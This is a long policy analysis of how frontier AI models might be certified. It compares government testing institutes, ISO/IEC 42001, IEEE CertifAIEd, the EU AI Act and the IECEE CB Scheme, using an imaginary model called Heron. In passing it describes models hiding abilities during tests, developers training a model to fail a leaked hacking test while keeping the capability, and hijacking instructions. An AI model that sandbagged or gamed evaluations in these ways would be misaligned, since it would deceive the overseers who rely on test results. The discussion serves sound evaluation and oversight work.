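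*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to provide enough information for people to understand, trust and use their results responsibly. That is usually much more than fits on a certificate, since a certifier would have to include the model's version and settings, the number of independent trials, the differences between the test and real use, and any evidence the developer withheld.

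### The government institutes

The UK's AISI, which had studied more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025, has the most extensive public record of any government tester. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. The two tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which they found to be worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Both institutes have mostly relied on companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, whereas the European Commission can demand access by law.

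Britain, the United States and the EU belong to an international network of institutes, along with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped "safety" and described the work more exactly.

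The members compare methods partly by testing systems together. In July 2025, one joint exercise examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or could be used for fraud and cyberattacks. Joint tests can reveal differences that a comparison of published scores would miss, such as one institute giving an agent more time than another. The members also publish guidance, including a February 2026 list of agreed practices and open questions. The network's *Best Practice* (2026), published when the members met in Seoul that July, covers automated evaluations of large language models, with topics such as how to define an evaluation's aims and select its tests. Agreement on such matters would make results from Singapore and London easier to compare, even if the two governments disagreed about how much risk to accept.

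None of the institutes appears to pass or fail frontier models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets four priorities for its members: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. It refers to shared ways of interpreting tests but does not mention certification. AISI likewise says its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is not meant to compare particular models or developers. A health ministry would find useful evidence in the institutes' publications, but no decision on whether a model was safe enough to buy.

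AISI's support for OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest to certification, but the institute did not decide whether the model should go on sale. AISI's tests ended on 13 November, according to Constantin. OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and AISI published its results on 1 December, after customers had been using the model for about two weeks.

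## What existing AI certificates attest

None of the government institutes passes or fails frontier models, but companies can already obtain certificates with "AI" in the title. A company with one may have shown auditors its internal procedures or submitted evidence about a single product. European law also allows a company to declare a system compliant based on its own assessment.

### ISO/IEC 42001

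IEC (2023) presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a structured way for an organisation to manage the risks and opportunities of AI. It is the AI counterpart of ISO 9001, the quality management standard. An organisation writes an AI policy, assesses its risks and chooses controls for them. It lists these controls in a "statement of applicability", which auditors use to define what the certificate covers. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard published in July 2025, sets rules for the certifiers (ISO, 2025).

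Suppose the company that makes the hospital triage model applies for a certificate. The certifier must first ask whether the company will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides it cannot audit properly without this material, the audit must wait until the company grants access. Otherwise the auditors proceed without it. That is reasonable for an audit of procedures, but it means a company can earn the certificate without showing the auditors its code.

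In stage 1, the auditors study the company's AI policy, risk assessment and other documents, and report on whether the company is ready for the main audit. In stage 2, they check whether the company does what its documents say. *ISO/IEC 17021-1*, the general standard for such audits, requires auditors to warn the company that examining only a sample of the evidence leaves some uncertainty. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces this rule in a checklist for certifiers, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

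The company must correct any major failing before it can get the certificate. If the certifier cannot verify the correction within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor failing, the company only needs an acceptable plan to correct it.

The three-year term and yearly visits are the same as for ISO 9001. The first visit must come within 12 months of the certification decision. The yearly visits can be partial, but they must cover complaints and changes, and auditors carry out a fuller audit before renewal. The certifier may also send auditors unannounced to investigate a complaint. It must suspend a client that refuses the regular visits or seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements. Suspensions seldom exceed six months, and if the client still has not fixed the problem, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

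The main limitation is that the audit compares the company largely with its own plans. Auditors must confirm that the company has identified the necessary controls "based on the risk assessment", which the company writes itself. They must also check that this assessment reflects what the company does, so the assessment cannot ignore an obvious danger within the certificate's scope. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. The audit also does not establish that the company obeys the law. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, repeats the general standard's note that such an audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

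According to ISO, an AI management auditor must have worked full-time in information technology or data protection for at least four years, but needs only one year's experience with AI. The leader of an audit team must normally have taken part in three AI management audits, though three information-security audits are accepted instead until the end of 2027. Someone with this background can check whether a company reviews its models before release, but judging whether a frontier model is hiding an ability during a test takes quite different skills.

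a&s Adria's *Suprema Obtains ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems* describes a typical scope. Suprema makes access-control equipment, and its certificate covers AI for biometric authentication and identity verification in two product lines and a software platform. A customer learns that Suprema has a system for managing the risks of this AI, but not how often a reader opens the door to the wrong person.

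Frontier developers also hold these certificates. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, and in July 2026 it disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's break-in. A company can have sound procedures and still be surprised by its models, so the incidents do not prove that the auditors made a mistake. They do illustrate how little outsiders can learn about a model's behaviour from the certificate.

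ISO tries to prevent customers from mistaking the certificate for approval of a product. The certificate must include a notice that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The certifier's contract must also forbid the client from implying that the certifier has approved a product, and a client that does so can lose its certificate.

### IEEE CertifAIEd

IEEE's standards association (IEEE SA) certifies products through its CertifAIEd programme, which assesses individual AI systems against ethical criteria. IEEE SA's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd™ Assessment Process* describes four phases. The applicant first explains the system to an authorised assessor, and they agree on what to assess. They then consider how the system might support or undermine 26 values, such as dignity and fairness. The resulting risk profile determines which of four sets of criteria apply: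 transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy.

In the third phase, the applicant gathers evidence that the system meets each criterion and compiles it into a "Case for Ethics". The assessor comments on the evidence along the way. A separate certifier then reviews the case and, if satisfied, issues the certificate and adds the product to a public registry.

IEEE first tried its CertifAIEd framework on an email sorter at Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility group owned by the City of Vienna. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist there, describes the trial in IEEE SA's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*. The group's energy company received more than 1,000 emails a day, and the software assigned each to one of about 15 categories. An employee still read every email and decided how to handle it. Five IEEE experts judged the system to be low-risk, so it had to meet only some of the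 accountability criteria and none of the criteria in the other three sets.

Vienna's certification covered only an email sorter, but the assessment used 43 criteria, ranging from error analysis to "avoidance of inaction, delay and indifference". The Case for Ethics ran to 150 pages and included screenshots, meeting minutes and organisation charts. IEEE SA's *City of Vienna Earns IEEE AI Ethics Certification Mark* (November 2021) announced that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark. Readers could easily have supposed that IEEE had assessed more of the city's AI.

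CertifAIEd comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to judging an AI system, but it relies heavily on documents the applicant supplies. IEEE describes the programme as an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation. The certifier reviews the applicant's evidence, which may include test results, whereas AISI tests a model by attacking it.

A later certificate, IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification*, covers version 06.2024 of Digicust's product DEXTER IDP. Because it names the version, a customer can check whether it matches the software on sale. For details, the certificate refers to an assessment report that IEEE issued to Digicust, and IEEE disclaims all liability. According to PresseBox, the process took about a year. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within months of GPT-6 Astra, so a certificate that took that long could arrive after the model's successor.

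The evidence of uptake concerns training more than certified products. IEEE SA's *The Need for IEEE CertifAIEd™* lists about 300 authorised assessors, with large groups in the United States, Malaysia and South Korea. This is a substantial workforce, but the list does not show how many products they have assessed or how many failed.

IEEE also offers a lesser mark, which buyers might confuse with the certificate. According to IEEE SA's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program*, a licensed assessor can carry out a "basic review" and let the company use the words "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE says this review does not meet the requirements for certification. The company pays $499 a year for a place in the registry of assessed products, and a one-time fee of $2,999 if it upgrades to a full certificate.

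Other certifiers have begun to examine AI in products with a narrow purpose. UL Solutions, an American product-safety company, has issued its first certificates under a scheme called UL 3115 to an energy management system and a platform for running buildings, according to Panel Builder US's *UL Solutions Issues First Certifications Under AI Safety Testing Service*. The assessments covered robustness and reliability. Failure is easier to define for a system that controls a building's cooling than for a general-purpose model.

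It is harder to establish whether certificates make companies behave better. IEEE SA claims that its process often reveals possible failures and design improvements, but it also sells the process. Schabus found many useful pointers in the experts' feedback, but he mentions no change that Wiener Stadtwerke made to the email sorter as a result. A convincing study would follow similar companies before and after some of them obtained certificates, and compare their incidents. Simply comparing certified companies with the rest would be misleading, because careful companies may be more likely to apply.

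### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 and CertifAIEd are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU. With some exceptions, a system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. AI in certain products, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk if the product already needs an outside assessment under other EU laws.

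For most of the listed uses, providers assess their own systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must check its quality management system and compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements on matters such as training data, accuracy and human oversight. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. Because this is a first-party declaration, the marking does not mean that an outsider has examined the software.

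The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition cameras. The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has issued them, equivalent specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority. AI in a medical device generally goes through the existing procedure for such devices, which often involves a notified body.

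Notified bodies can investigate a biometric system more deeply than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would. They can examine the training and testing data, and must run their own tests if they are not satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, they can demand access to the trained model. Their certificates last up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. Notified bodies can suspend or withdraw a certificate during that time.

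Harmonised standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical detail. The European Commission asks European standards organisations to write them, then publishes references in the EU's *Official Journal* to those it accepts. A provider that follows an accepted standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary.

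Following a European standard creates a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act only if the standard is referenced in the *Official Journal*. SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards institute, sells ISO/IEC 42001 with the prefix "EN", which marks it as a European standard, but the prefix alone does not create this presumption. Following the CertifAIEd criteria does not create it without such a reference either, although IEEE SA advertises their close alignment with the Act.

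Delays in writing the harmonised standards were a major reason for changing the timetable. The 2026 amendments postponed the requirements for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The EU AI Act does not provide for notified bodies to certify frontier models. It regulates general-purpose models separately, through duties such as documentation and, for the most powerful models, evaluation and incident reporting. If a company builds a frontier model into hiring software, the Act requires an assessment of the hiring software.

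| | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | How an organisation manages AI | A named AI product, service or system | An AI system and the provider's quality management |
| Assessor | An independent certifier | An authorised assessor, then a separate certifier | The provider for most listed uses; a notified body in some cases |
| Evidence | Documents, interviews and observation | A Case for Ethics compiled by the applicant | Technical documentation and test results; a notified body may run its own tests |
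| Duration | Normally three years, with yearly visits | The DEXTER IDP certificate names one version | Up to four or five years for a notified body's certificate |
| Consequence of failure | No certificate, but sales can continue | No certificate or mark, but sales can continue | The provider may not sell the system in the EU, and may be fined if it does |

### A certificate for a frontier model

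Suppose a developer wants a certificate for Heron 4.1, an imaginary frontier model. A useful certificate might contain the following entries.

| Line | Entry | Nearest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's procedures | Follows its written procedures for testing and release | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Version | Heron 4.1, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, with the safeguards of 1 March 2027 | CertifAIEd names a product version |
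| Permitted use | Office work and programming on the developer's servers, with a web browser; no control of industrial equipment | The AI Act considers the intended purpose of high-risk systems, but does not certify general-purpose models |
| Hacking test | No success in 20 attempts on a named cyber range with safeguards off; 95% upper bound of 14% | AISI runs such tests but does not certify models |
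| Behaviour test | No unauthorised attacks in 600 simulated jobs; unknown how often the model recognised the test | AISI, as above |
| Safeguard test | Four experts needed 60 hours to obtain forbidden help | AISI, as above |
| Evidence withheld | Training data and two internal reports | ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers ask what a client will withhold, but normally keep the answer confidential |
| Expiry | 1 September 2027 | Existing schemes set dates, but usually years ahead |
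| Grounds for withdrawal | Changes to the weights, tools or safeguards; theft of the weights; failure to report an incident | ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can withdraw certificates for failures of management |

None of the three schemes could supply the test results. AISI could, but someone would still have to decide whether they were good enough. An attacker who kept trying would probably break in with a model that succeeded 14% of the time, so the hacking result is less reassuring than it sounds. Governments might reasonably disagree about how low the upper bound should be.

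The permitted use would also be difficult to certify. The developer can monitor customers who use the model on its servers and block those who break the restriction, although some will get around the controls. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can ignore the restriction, and withdrawing the certificate will not remove the copies already downloaded.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, would void the certificate immediately. If a hospital fine-tuned Heron on its patient records, the weights would no longer match the fingerprint, and the test results would describe a different model. The change might be harmless, but fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The certifier would have to repeat at least the safeguard and behaviour tests before certifying the hospital's version.

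A new tool is easier to overlook because it leaves the weights unchanged. If the developer lets Heron run commands on a customer's computers, the fingerprint still matches, but the model can do things that the evaluators never tested. The certificate therefore has to list the model's tools, and adding a significant one should void the certificate until the certifier has tested the model with it.

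An ordinary update would also void the certificate. Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so a customer could unknowingly be using a different model from the certified one. Each update would need a new fingerprint and new tests. Some of these tests would be cheap to run, as tests on AISI's cyber range were, but experts with time to interpret the results would be much harder to find.

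The AI Act offers a partial solution. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count if the provider specified and assessed them in advance. Heron's developer could likewise declare that it would update the model's knowledge of current events every month, and the certifier could approve a short set of tests for those updates. Any larger change, or a worse result on the short tests, would require a full assessment. This would work only if the developer could predict the effects of its updates fairly well, which is harder with a frontier model than with software for ranking job applicants.

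A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 must promptly report anything that may affect its management system, such as a new owner, different key staff or a major change in its processes. These changes do not necessarily require a new audit. The standard's examples do not include a new model, so a developer that followed its procedures could release several models between the auditors' yearly visits and keep the same certificate.

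Heron's certificate could also become unreliable even if the model did not change. If researchers published an attack that got past the model's safeguards in ten minutes, the 60-hour result would be obsolete that day. The certifier would have to follow new research and be ready to suspend certificates between scheduled tests. It would also need a quick way to tell customers, since a hospital that had checked the certificate in March would have little reason to look again before September.

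## Extending ISO, IEC, ITU and IEEE into certifying AI systems

Someone would have to decide whether Heron's test results were good enough, and other countries would have to accept the decision. Several proposals give this work to ISO, IEC, ITU and IEEE, or to a new body built on them. The number of their AI standards grew from 3 in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). But to certify frontier models, the four organisations would also need requirements that a laboratory can test, a faster way to update those requirements, accredited laboratories, access to developers' secrets and a way to withdraw certificates.

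### Requirements a laboratory can test

Standards committees started with the easier documents. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy paper on government bodies such as AISI, found that the committees had concentrated on defining terms and were moving on to how organisations should manage AI. They had done less on measurement and product testing, which a certifier of frontier models needs most. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted that standards bodies had not even agreed on definitions of fairness, safety or transparency, so two laboratories could both test Heron for safety and measure different things.

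SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has begun to fill this gap. IEC reports that the committee published ISO/IEC TS 42119, the first in a series on testing AI systems, in 2025. Its draft framework for describing what AI systems can do went out for public comment in June 2026, according to LSD's *prEN ISO/IEC 42102* (2026).

Another proposal would standardise how certifiers describe the system they are assessing. Without a standard, one certifier might assess Heron's weights alone while another included its safeguards and web browser, and both certificates would be labelled "Heron 4.1". BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741* explains that such inconsistencies make it hard to compare results between certifiers and countries. The project was still a proposal in July 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*.

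The most relevant project is ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing certification schemes for AI systems. A June 2024 draft, which India's standards bureau, BIS, has put online, records a disagreement among the experts. Some thought the strongest assurance would come from two certificates, one for the AI system and one for the developer's management system. Others replied that many product schemes already examine the manufacturer's management, and that a new label for the combination would confuse buyers. Both groups would still examine the developer's procedures as well as its model.

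None of these projects appears to set a pass mark, perhaps because a committee might never agree on one, so each scheme owner would have to choose its own.

### Three years and a few months

ISO/IEC 42007 is on course to take about three years from project approval to publication, as ISO standards usually do. The ballot on starting the project opened on 2 July 2024, and SC 42 registered the project that November (Genorma, *ISO/IEC AWI 42007*). The committee began voting on a draft a year later (ISS, *ISO/IEC CD 42007*). A more advanced draft followed in August 2026, with comments due by 3 November (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007*, 2026). The German accreditation body DAkkS, which is helping to write the standard, expects publication in late 2027.

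The first ballot opened before OpenAI released o1, and the comment period closed days before the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which came only months after GPT-6 Astra. A developer that releases a new model every three months will release a dozen during a three-year project. ISO/IEC 42007 is also only guidance for the people who will then have to write the schemes.

Under rules in force since 5 October 2026, ISO will automatically cancel any project that does not reach approval within 36 months (ISO, 2026). A full international standard can have one extension of up to 12 months. The committee may also spend up to 24 months on preliminary work before it proposes the project, so an idea could take six years to become an approved standard without missing a deadline. The rules allow an 8-week ballot on new projects instead of a 12-week one, but this saves only a month.

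Deadlines could also make it easier for national bodies to stop a standard they dislike, a long-standing member of the joint committee on information security warns in *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, on the blog ISO27001security. Those bodies would only have to raise enough side issues to keep the experts arguing until time ran out. The member, who admits to a somewhat jaundiced view, also expects some standards to be less polished.

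Keeping a standard current may matter as much as finishing it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* notes that committees typically revise standards every five years, although they can start sooner. From May 2027 each committee will manage its own revision timetable, so SC 42 will be able to move faster if its members want to.

To get around the problem, the standard could cover only the parts that change slowly, such as how to choose a sample and report uncertainty. The tests themselves would be in a separate list that laboratories could update every few weeks. IEC's system for electrical products already does something similar. Its committee of testing laboratories issues "decision sheets" on how to apply a standard, and every laboratory in the system must follow them.

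### How the CB Scheme works

That system, the CB (certification bodies) Scheme, is the closest working precedent for an international AI certificate. A European commission on electrical testing created the scheme, and IEC took it over in 1985, according to *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* by IECEE, the part of IEC that runs it. The scheme had 54 member countries in 2025. Computers, office machines and household appliances accounted for 60% of its certificates between 2014 and 2018 (IECEE, 2019).

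A Vietnamese company that makes rice cookers and wants to sell them in Brazil and Germany can apply to a certifier in any member country that is authorized to certify household appliances. That certifier assigns a laboratory, which tests a sample against the IEC safety standard. The company can ask the laboratory to test at the same time for "national differences", the points where Brazilian or German requirements depart from the IEC standard, for example because of the climate or the way buildings are wired. Each country must declare its differences in advance, and IECEE publishes them.

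The laboratory writes a report that goes through the standard clause by clause, with photographs and circuit diagrams. The certifier checks the report and issues a test certificate. The company then sends both documents to certifiers in Brazil and Germany, who may ask for a sample to make sure it is the same rice cooker but normally do not test it again. Each grants its own national mark, a step for which IECEE gives a time of 15 working days.

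The certifiers in Brazil and Germany need a reason to trust a laboratory they have never visited. IECEE's *About the CB Scheme* describes how members check one another. Before a certifier or laboratory joins, a team of experts from other members inspects it and reports to the whole membership. Laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, which show whether they get consistent results. A certifier that issues certificates must accept other certifiers' certificates for the same standards, so a lenient member would affect all of them. A board of appeal hears disputes and formal complaints from members and others affected. The Carnegie Council's papers offered less than this to the hospital and the developer in their argument over two deaths.

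IECEE has a task force on AI, whose remit covers both AI inside products and certifiers' use of AI, according to IECEE's website. AI inside products seems the natural place to start, because the scheme already covers medical equipment, industrial controls and household appliances. For example, a certifier could add a test of the software that decides when a rice cooker switches off. A general-purpose model is much less like the products the scheme has handled.

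### Where Heron would get stuck

Suppose Heron's American developer wants to use the same route to reach customers in Brazil and Kenya. It applies to an American certifier, which needs a testing laboratory. An accreditor can confirm that a laboratory is competent to use a particular method, but no standard method exists for testing whether a frontier model can break into a company's network. AISI and METR have the skills, but neither certifies models. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes*, most government institutes would need a new mandate and more staff before they could even set standards.

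Proficiency tests could help here. Ten laboratories could examine the same open-weight model, which anyone can download, and compare their findings. If nine got the model to complete an attack and the tenth did not, the tenth would probably need to improve its prompting or tools. The government institutes' joint tests are a modest version of this.

A rice cooker manufacturer can buy IEC's safety standard before designing its product, and the product will be safer as a result. But if Heron's developer obtained the hacking test in advance, it could train the model to fail the test while leaving its hacking ability largely intact. Laboratories would therefore have to publish the procedure but keep the test cases secret, perhaps with a different set in each laboratory. A Kenyan certifier would then have to rely on results it could not check against a published list of questions.

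The laboratory also needs access to things the developer wants to hide. The CB Scheme has long allowed testing on a manufacturer's premises, under arrangements that give the manufacturer varying amounts of freedom.

| Arrangement | Who carries out the tests | What the outsiders do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at manufacturer's premises | The certifier's or laboratory's staff | Everything, using the manufacturer's laboratory |
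| Witnessed testing | The manufacturer's staff | Watch every test and complete the report |
| Supervised testing | The manufacturer's staff | Watch every test at first, then only some |
| Recognised testing | The manufacturer's staff, who also sign the report | Assess the laboratory regularly and verify each report |

These arrangements are common. IEC reports that in 2025 the scheme included 2,101 client testing facilities, more than three times the number of its testing laboratories. The strictest arrangement would suit Heron well, because outside staff could test the model in the developer's own building without the weights ever leaving. Recognised testing would be a poor choice for dangerous capabilities, because the developer would be testing itself, and a missed capability is harder to notice in a report than an overheating wire.

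Secrecy becomes a problem again when the report is sent abroad. Just as a report on a rice cooker contains its circuit diagrams, a comparable report on Heron would describe how its safeguards work and which attacks came closest to defeating them. The developer decides where to send the report, so it could avoid countries it did not trust, but then it could not sell Heron there. Before sending the report to other countries, it would want to remove the sensitive parts, and a foreign certifier might reasonably refuse a report without them.

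Countries would also differ more over AI systems than over electrical appliances. Wiring varies from country to country, but every government wants rice cookers to be safe from electric shock. Governments agree less on what a chatbot should refuse to discuss. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* mentions a Chinese draft standard with tests that a generative model must pass before registration, as well as Chinese work on "content security". One country might forbid an answer that another requires. A common certificate could still cover hacking or biological weapons, on which governments' interests are closer, and leave speech to national rules.

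Next, the Brazilian certifier would have to confirm that the model on sale was the one the laboratory tested. It can check a rice cooker by taking it apart, but Heron runs on the developer's servers, so the certifier would have to trust the developer's report of the weights' fingerprint or send somebody to check it. It could also repeat a few of the laboratory's tests through the ordinary service, which would reveal a large change but probably not a small one.

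The last difficulty is keeping a certificate valid when the product changes. According to IECEE's *Frequently asked questions*, a test certificate stays valid as long as the product matches the version first certified, unless the holder asks to cancel it. That works for a rice cooker that is made unchanged for years, but Heron's certificate would lapse with the next significant update, and the developer would have to send new documents to each country. If the developer made such updates monthly and the foreign certifiers took the full 15 working days each time, Heron would lack a valid foreign mark for most of the year.

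An emergency would be worse, for example if researchers in Kenya published an attack that defeats Heron's safeguards. The Kenyan certifier could cancel its own mark, but marks granted in other countries would still be subject to their own certifiers' rules. The members of an AI scheme would have to agree to act on one another's withdrawals within hours, and to list every current certificate in one place where customers' software could check it. Even then, withdrawing a certificate would stop sales only where a government required one to sell the system.

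### The standards exchange

The UN's advisory body recommended an "AI standards exchange", a more modest plan than turning standards organisations into certifiers. The exchange would bring those organisations together with technology companies, civil society groups and members of the UN's scientific panel. It would maintain a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, debate and evaluate the standards and the ways of making them, and identify where new ones were needed.

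ISO, IEC and ITU proposed a database of AI standards at a summit in India in October 2024, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025) reports that they launched it on 11 July 2025 with more than 700 standards and reports. IEEE contributed more than 100, according to IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* (2025). The database has since grown to more than 870 documents, including some still in development. ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* sorts them by industry and by the human activity that the AI system automates. It also offers news and training courses.

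A health ministry could use the database to find out which standards exist for AI in hospitals, but it might have to buy them, because the database contains only links, some of which lead to pages where standards are sold. The advisory body wanted debate and evaluation to help in choosing between conflicting standards, but the database gives little help with this. ITU planned a committee of the contributing standards bodies to oversee the database. These bodies are unlikely to publish harsh reviews of one another's work, and the committee as ITU describes it has no seats for civil society or the scientific panel. *UN adds to global AI governance push with centralized standards database* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the contributors themselves called the database only part of a solution.

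By late 2026, the register existed, but the evaluation and the search for gaps had hardly begun in public. The three organisations held a summit in Seoul in December 2025 that drew more than 300 participants from 65 countries, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The summit produced a joint statement of commitments but no test for frontier models.

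### Safety institutes and interim specifications

Government institutes already know how to test frontier models, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* proposes three ways to involve them in setting standards. It rates each for legitimacy, expertise and responsiveness, meaning how fast the group involved could write and revise standards. One of the groups is made up of the ten countries and the EU that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024.

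| Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models | Their network has published guidance on testing, but no thresholds |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents | No joint standard has appeared, and China is outside the network |
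| SC 42, with the institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work | Guidance on certification schemes is in draft |

The ratings are the paper's own judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible. A small group of allies can agree quickly on what level of danger is unacceptable, but countries outside the group will have little reason to accept its decision. SC 42 had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, so its approval would count for more, but most of these members are general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI. The paper proposes using all three models for different standards, with the institutes keeping them consistent.

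The group of allies has made the most progress, largely because the institutes had their own reasons to compare methods. Their July 2026 guidance on automated evaluations could become the basis of a standard, but they have not agreed on thresholds. American suspicion of China's motives in international organisations is an obstacle to cooperation between the two countries, and in 2024 the paper described it as the main one.

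An interim specification could combine the institutes' speed with the wider membership of SC 42. ISO and IEC publish "technical specifications" on subjects not yet ready for a full standard, such as TS 42119 on testing. These are easier to agree on, but the new rules give them the same 36 months as a standard, with no extension. It would be quicker for the institutes to write the specification themselves first. They could agree on one for hacking tests, for example, in a few months, start using it immediately, and submit it to SC 42 later, as the paper suggests for standards written by the Seoul signatories. In October 2026, ISO introduced an "Adoption Process" to replace two older routes by which its joint committee with IEC accepted ready-made documents. No institute appears to have used it yet for a test of frontier models.

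However, the first version of a specification tends to last. Laboratories would buy equipment and train staff to follow it, and by the time Brazil or Kenya could vote, changing it would be expensive.

### Who writes the standards

Companies supply many of the experts who draft standards. These experts know the products, and their employers pay for their time. The convenor of IECEE's task force on AI, for example, works for Huawei's Swiss subsidiary. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* warns that national standards bodies with little knowledge of AI may simply pass on what domestic companies want, and argues that advice from the institutes could prevent this. Among the alternatives to ISO and IEC, the paper describes IEEE as disproportionately American and cites criticism that ITU's procedures let through low-quality or politically motivated proposals, which led some large American companies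 to leave.

Poorer countries have much less influence. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in the African group, were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Those initiatives were not standards committees, but participation in certification is similarly uneven. Only three of the 53 countries that IECEE listed as members in 2019 were African: Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The fees are too small to explain this. A country pays 3,000 Swiss francs for membership and 1,000 each for a certifier and a laboratory, plus the cost of inspections. Building and staffing a laboratory costs far more.

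Taking part in the drafting is also expensive, because national bodies pay for travel and experts' time. ISO has encouraged "twinning", in which an experienced national body helps a newer one, but it has now moved the policy from its binding rules into separate guidance. Campaign groups also have to pay to read the documents, which can include drafts they want to comment on. DIN charges from €76.70 for the draft of ISO/IEC 42007.

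China has invested heavily in international AI standards. In November 2026 its market regulator reported 78 international AI standards projects. China leads 29 of them, on general subjects such as data and trustworthiness, and coordinates the other 49, which are for particular industries (Fu, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). These projects are separate from the 78 Chinese national standards that the regulator is having translated into 12 languages. According to Ji (2026), in *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？*, China has nearly 400 experts registered in ISO and IEC's work on AI, including 155 in SC 42, where two of them lead 40% of the working groups.

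China has less control over these standards than the figures suggest, but more influence. Despite its 155 experts, it has one vote on a draft, like every other participating member. But experts write the text that members vote on, so a country with people in every working group can shape a standard before most governments have read it. Many of the projects concern smart cities, warehouses and water systems, which have little to do with frontier models, but others are more relevant. One Chinese proposal covers attacks on models in use, such as hidden instructions that hijack a model or leaks of one customer's data to another. A good standard on that subject would be useful to certifiers in any country.

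The translations, which include Khmer and Lao versions, may matter as much as the votes. China has also started joint standards projects with Cambodia and Laos. A country that cannot afford to send experts to SC 42 may find it easier to adopt a Chinese standard already in its own language.

Defenders of the committees think the results are usable because the members are rivals. ISO's rules describe consensus, which requires members to resolve substantial objections, as a necessary condition for standards that will be "accepted and widely used". If engineers from Huawei and an American competitor agree on how to measure a model's resistance to hijacking, neither government can easily dismiss an unwelcome result as the other side's trick. This is a good argument for common methods of measurement, but a weaker one for thresholds, because rivals may agree only on a limit that all their products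 already meet.

It is weaker still for questions of rights. A committee writing a test for software that ranks job applicants has to decide how much more often the software may reject women than men and still pass. Engineers have no special authority to decide that, and applicants who lose jobs because of the decision have no say in it. In their joint statement from Seoul, ISO, IEC and ITU promised to take account of the social side of technology and to "deepen the understanding" of how standards and human rights affect each other, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). That could bring more human rights lawyers into the meetings, but it leaves the decision with the committee.

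A better division of labour would have legislatures set the limit and committees specify how to measure it, though the two tasks are hard to separate completely. One measure of fairness requires the software to accept the same share of men and women, and another requires it to make mistakes equally often about both. If the share of qualified applicants differs between the two groups, useful software generally cannot satisfy both measures. A legislature would therefore have to choose the measure as well as the limit.

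## Certifying national regulators instead of AI systems

Legislatures will set different limits on AI systems, and some will set none. A 2023 plan by Trager and colleagues would accept much of this variation. Under the plan, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards for AI regulation and certify the countries that met them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the IAIO wouldn't have to test individual AI systems or follow their updates. Its staff would instead have to judge whether each country's regulator does its job well.

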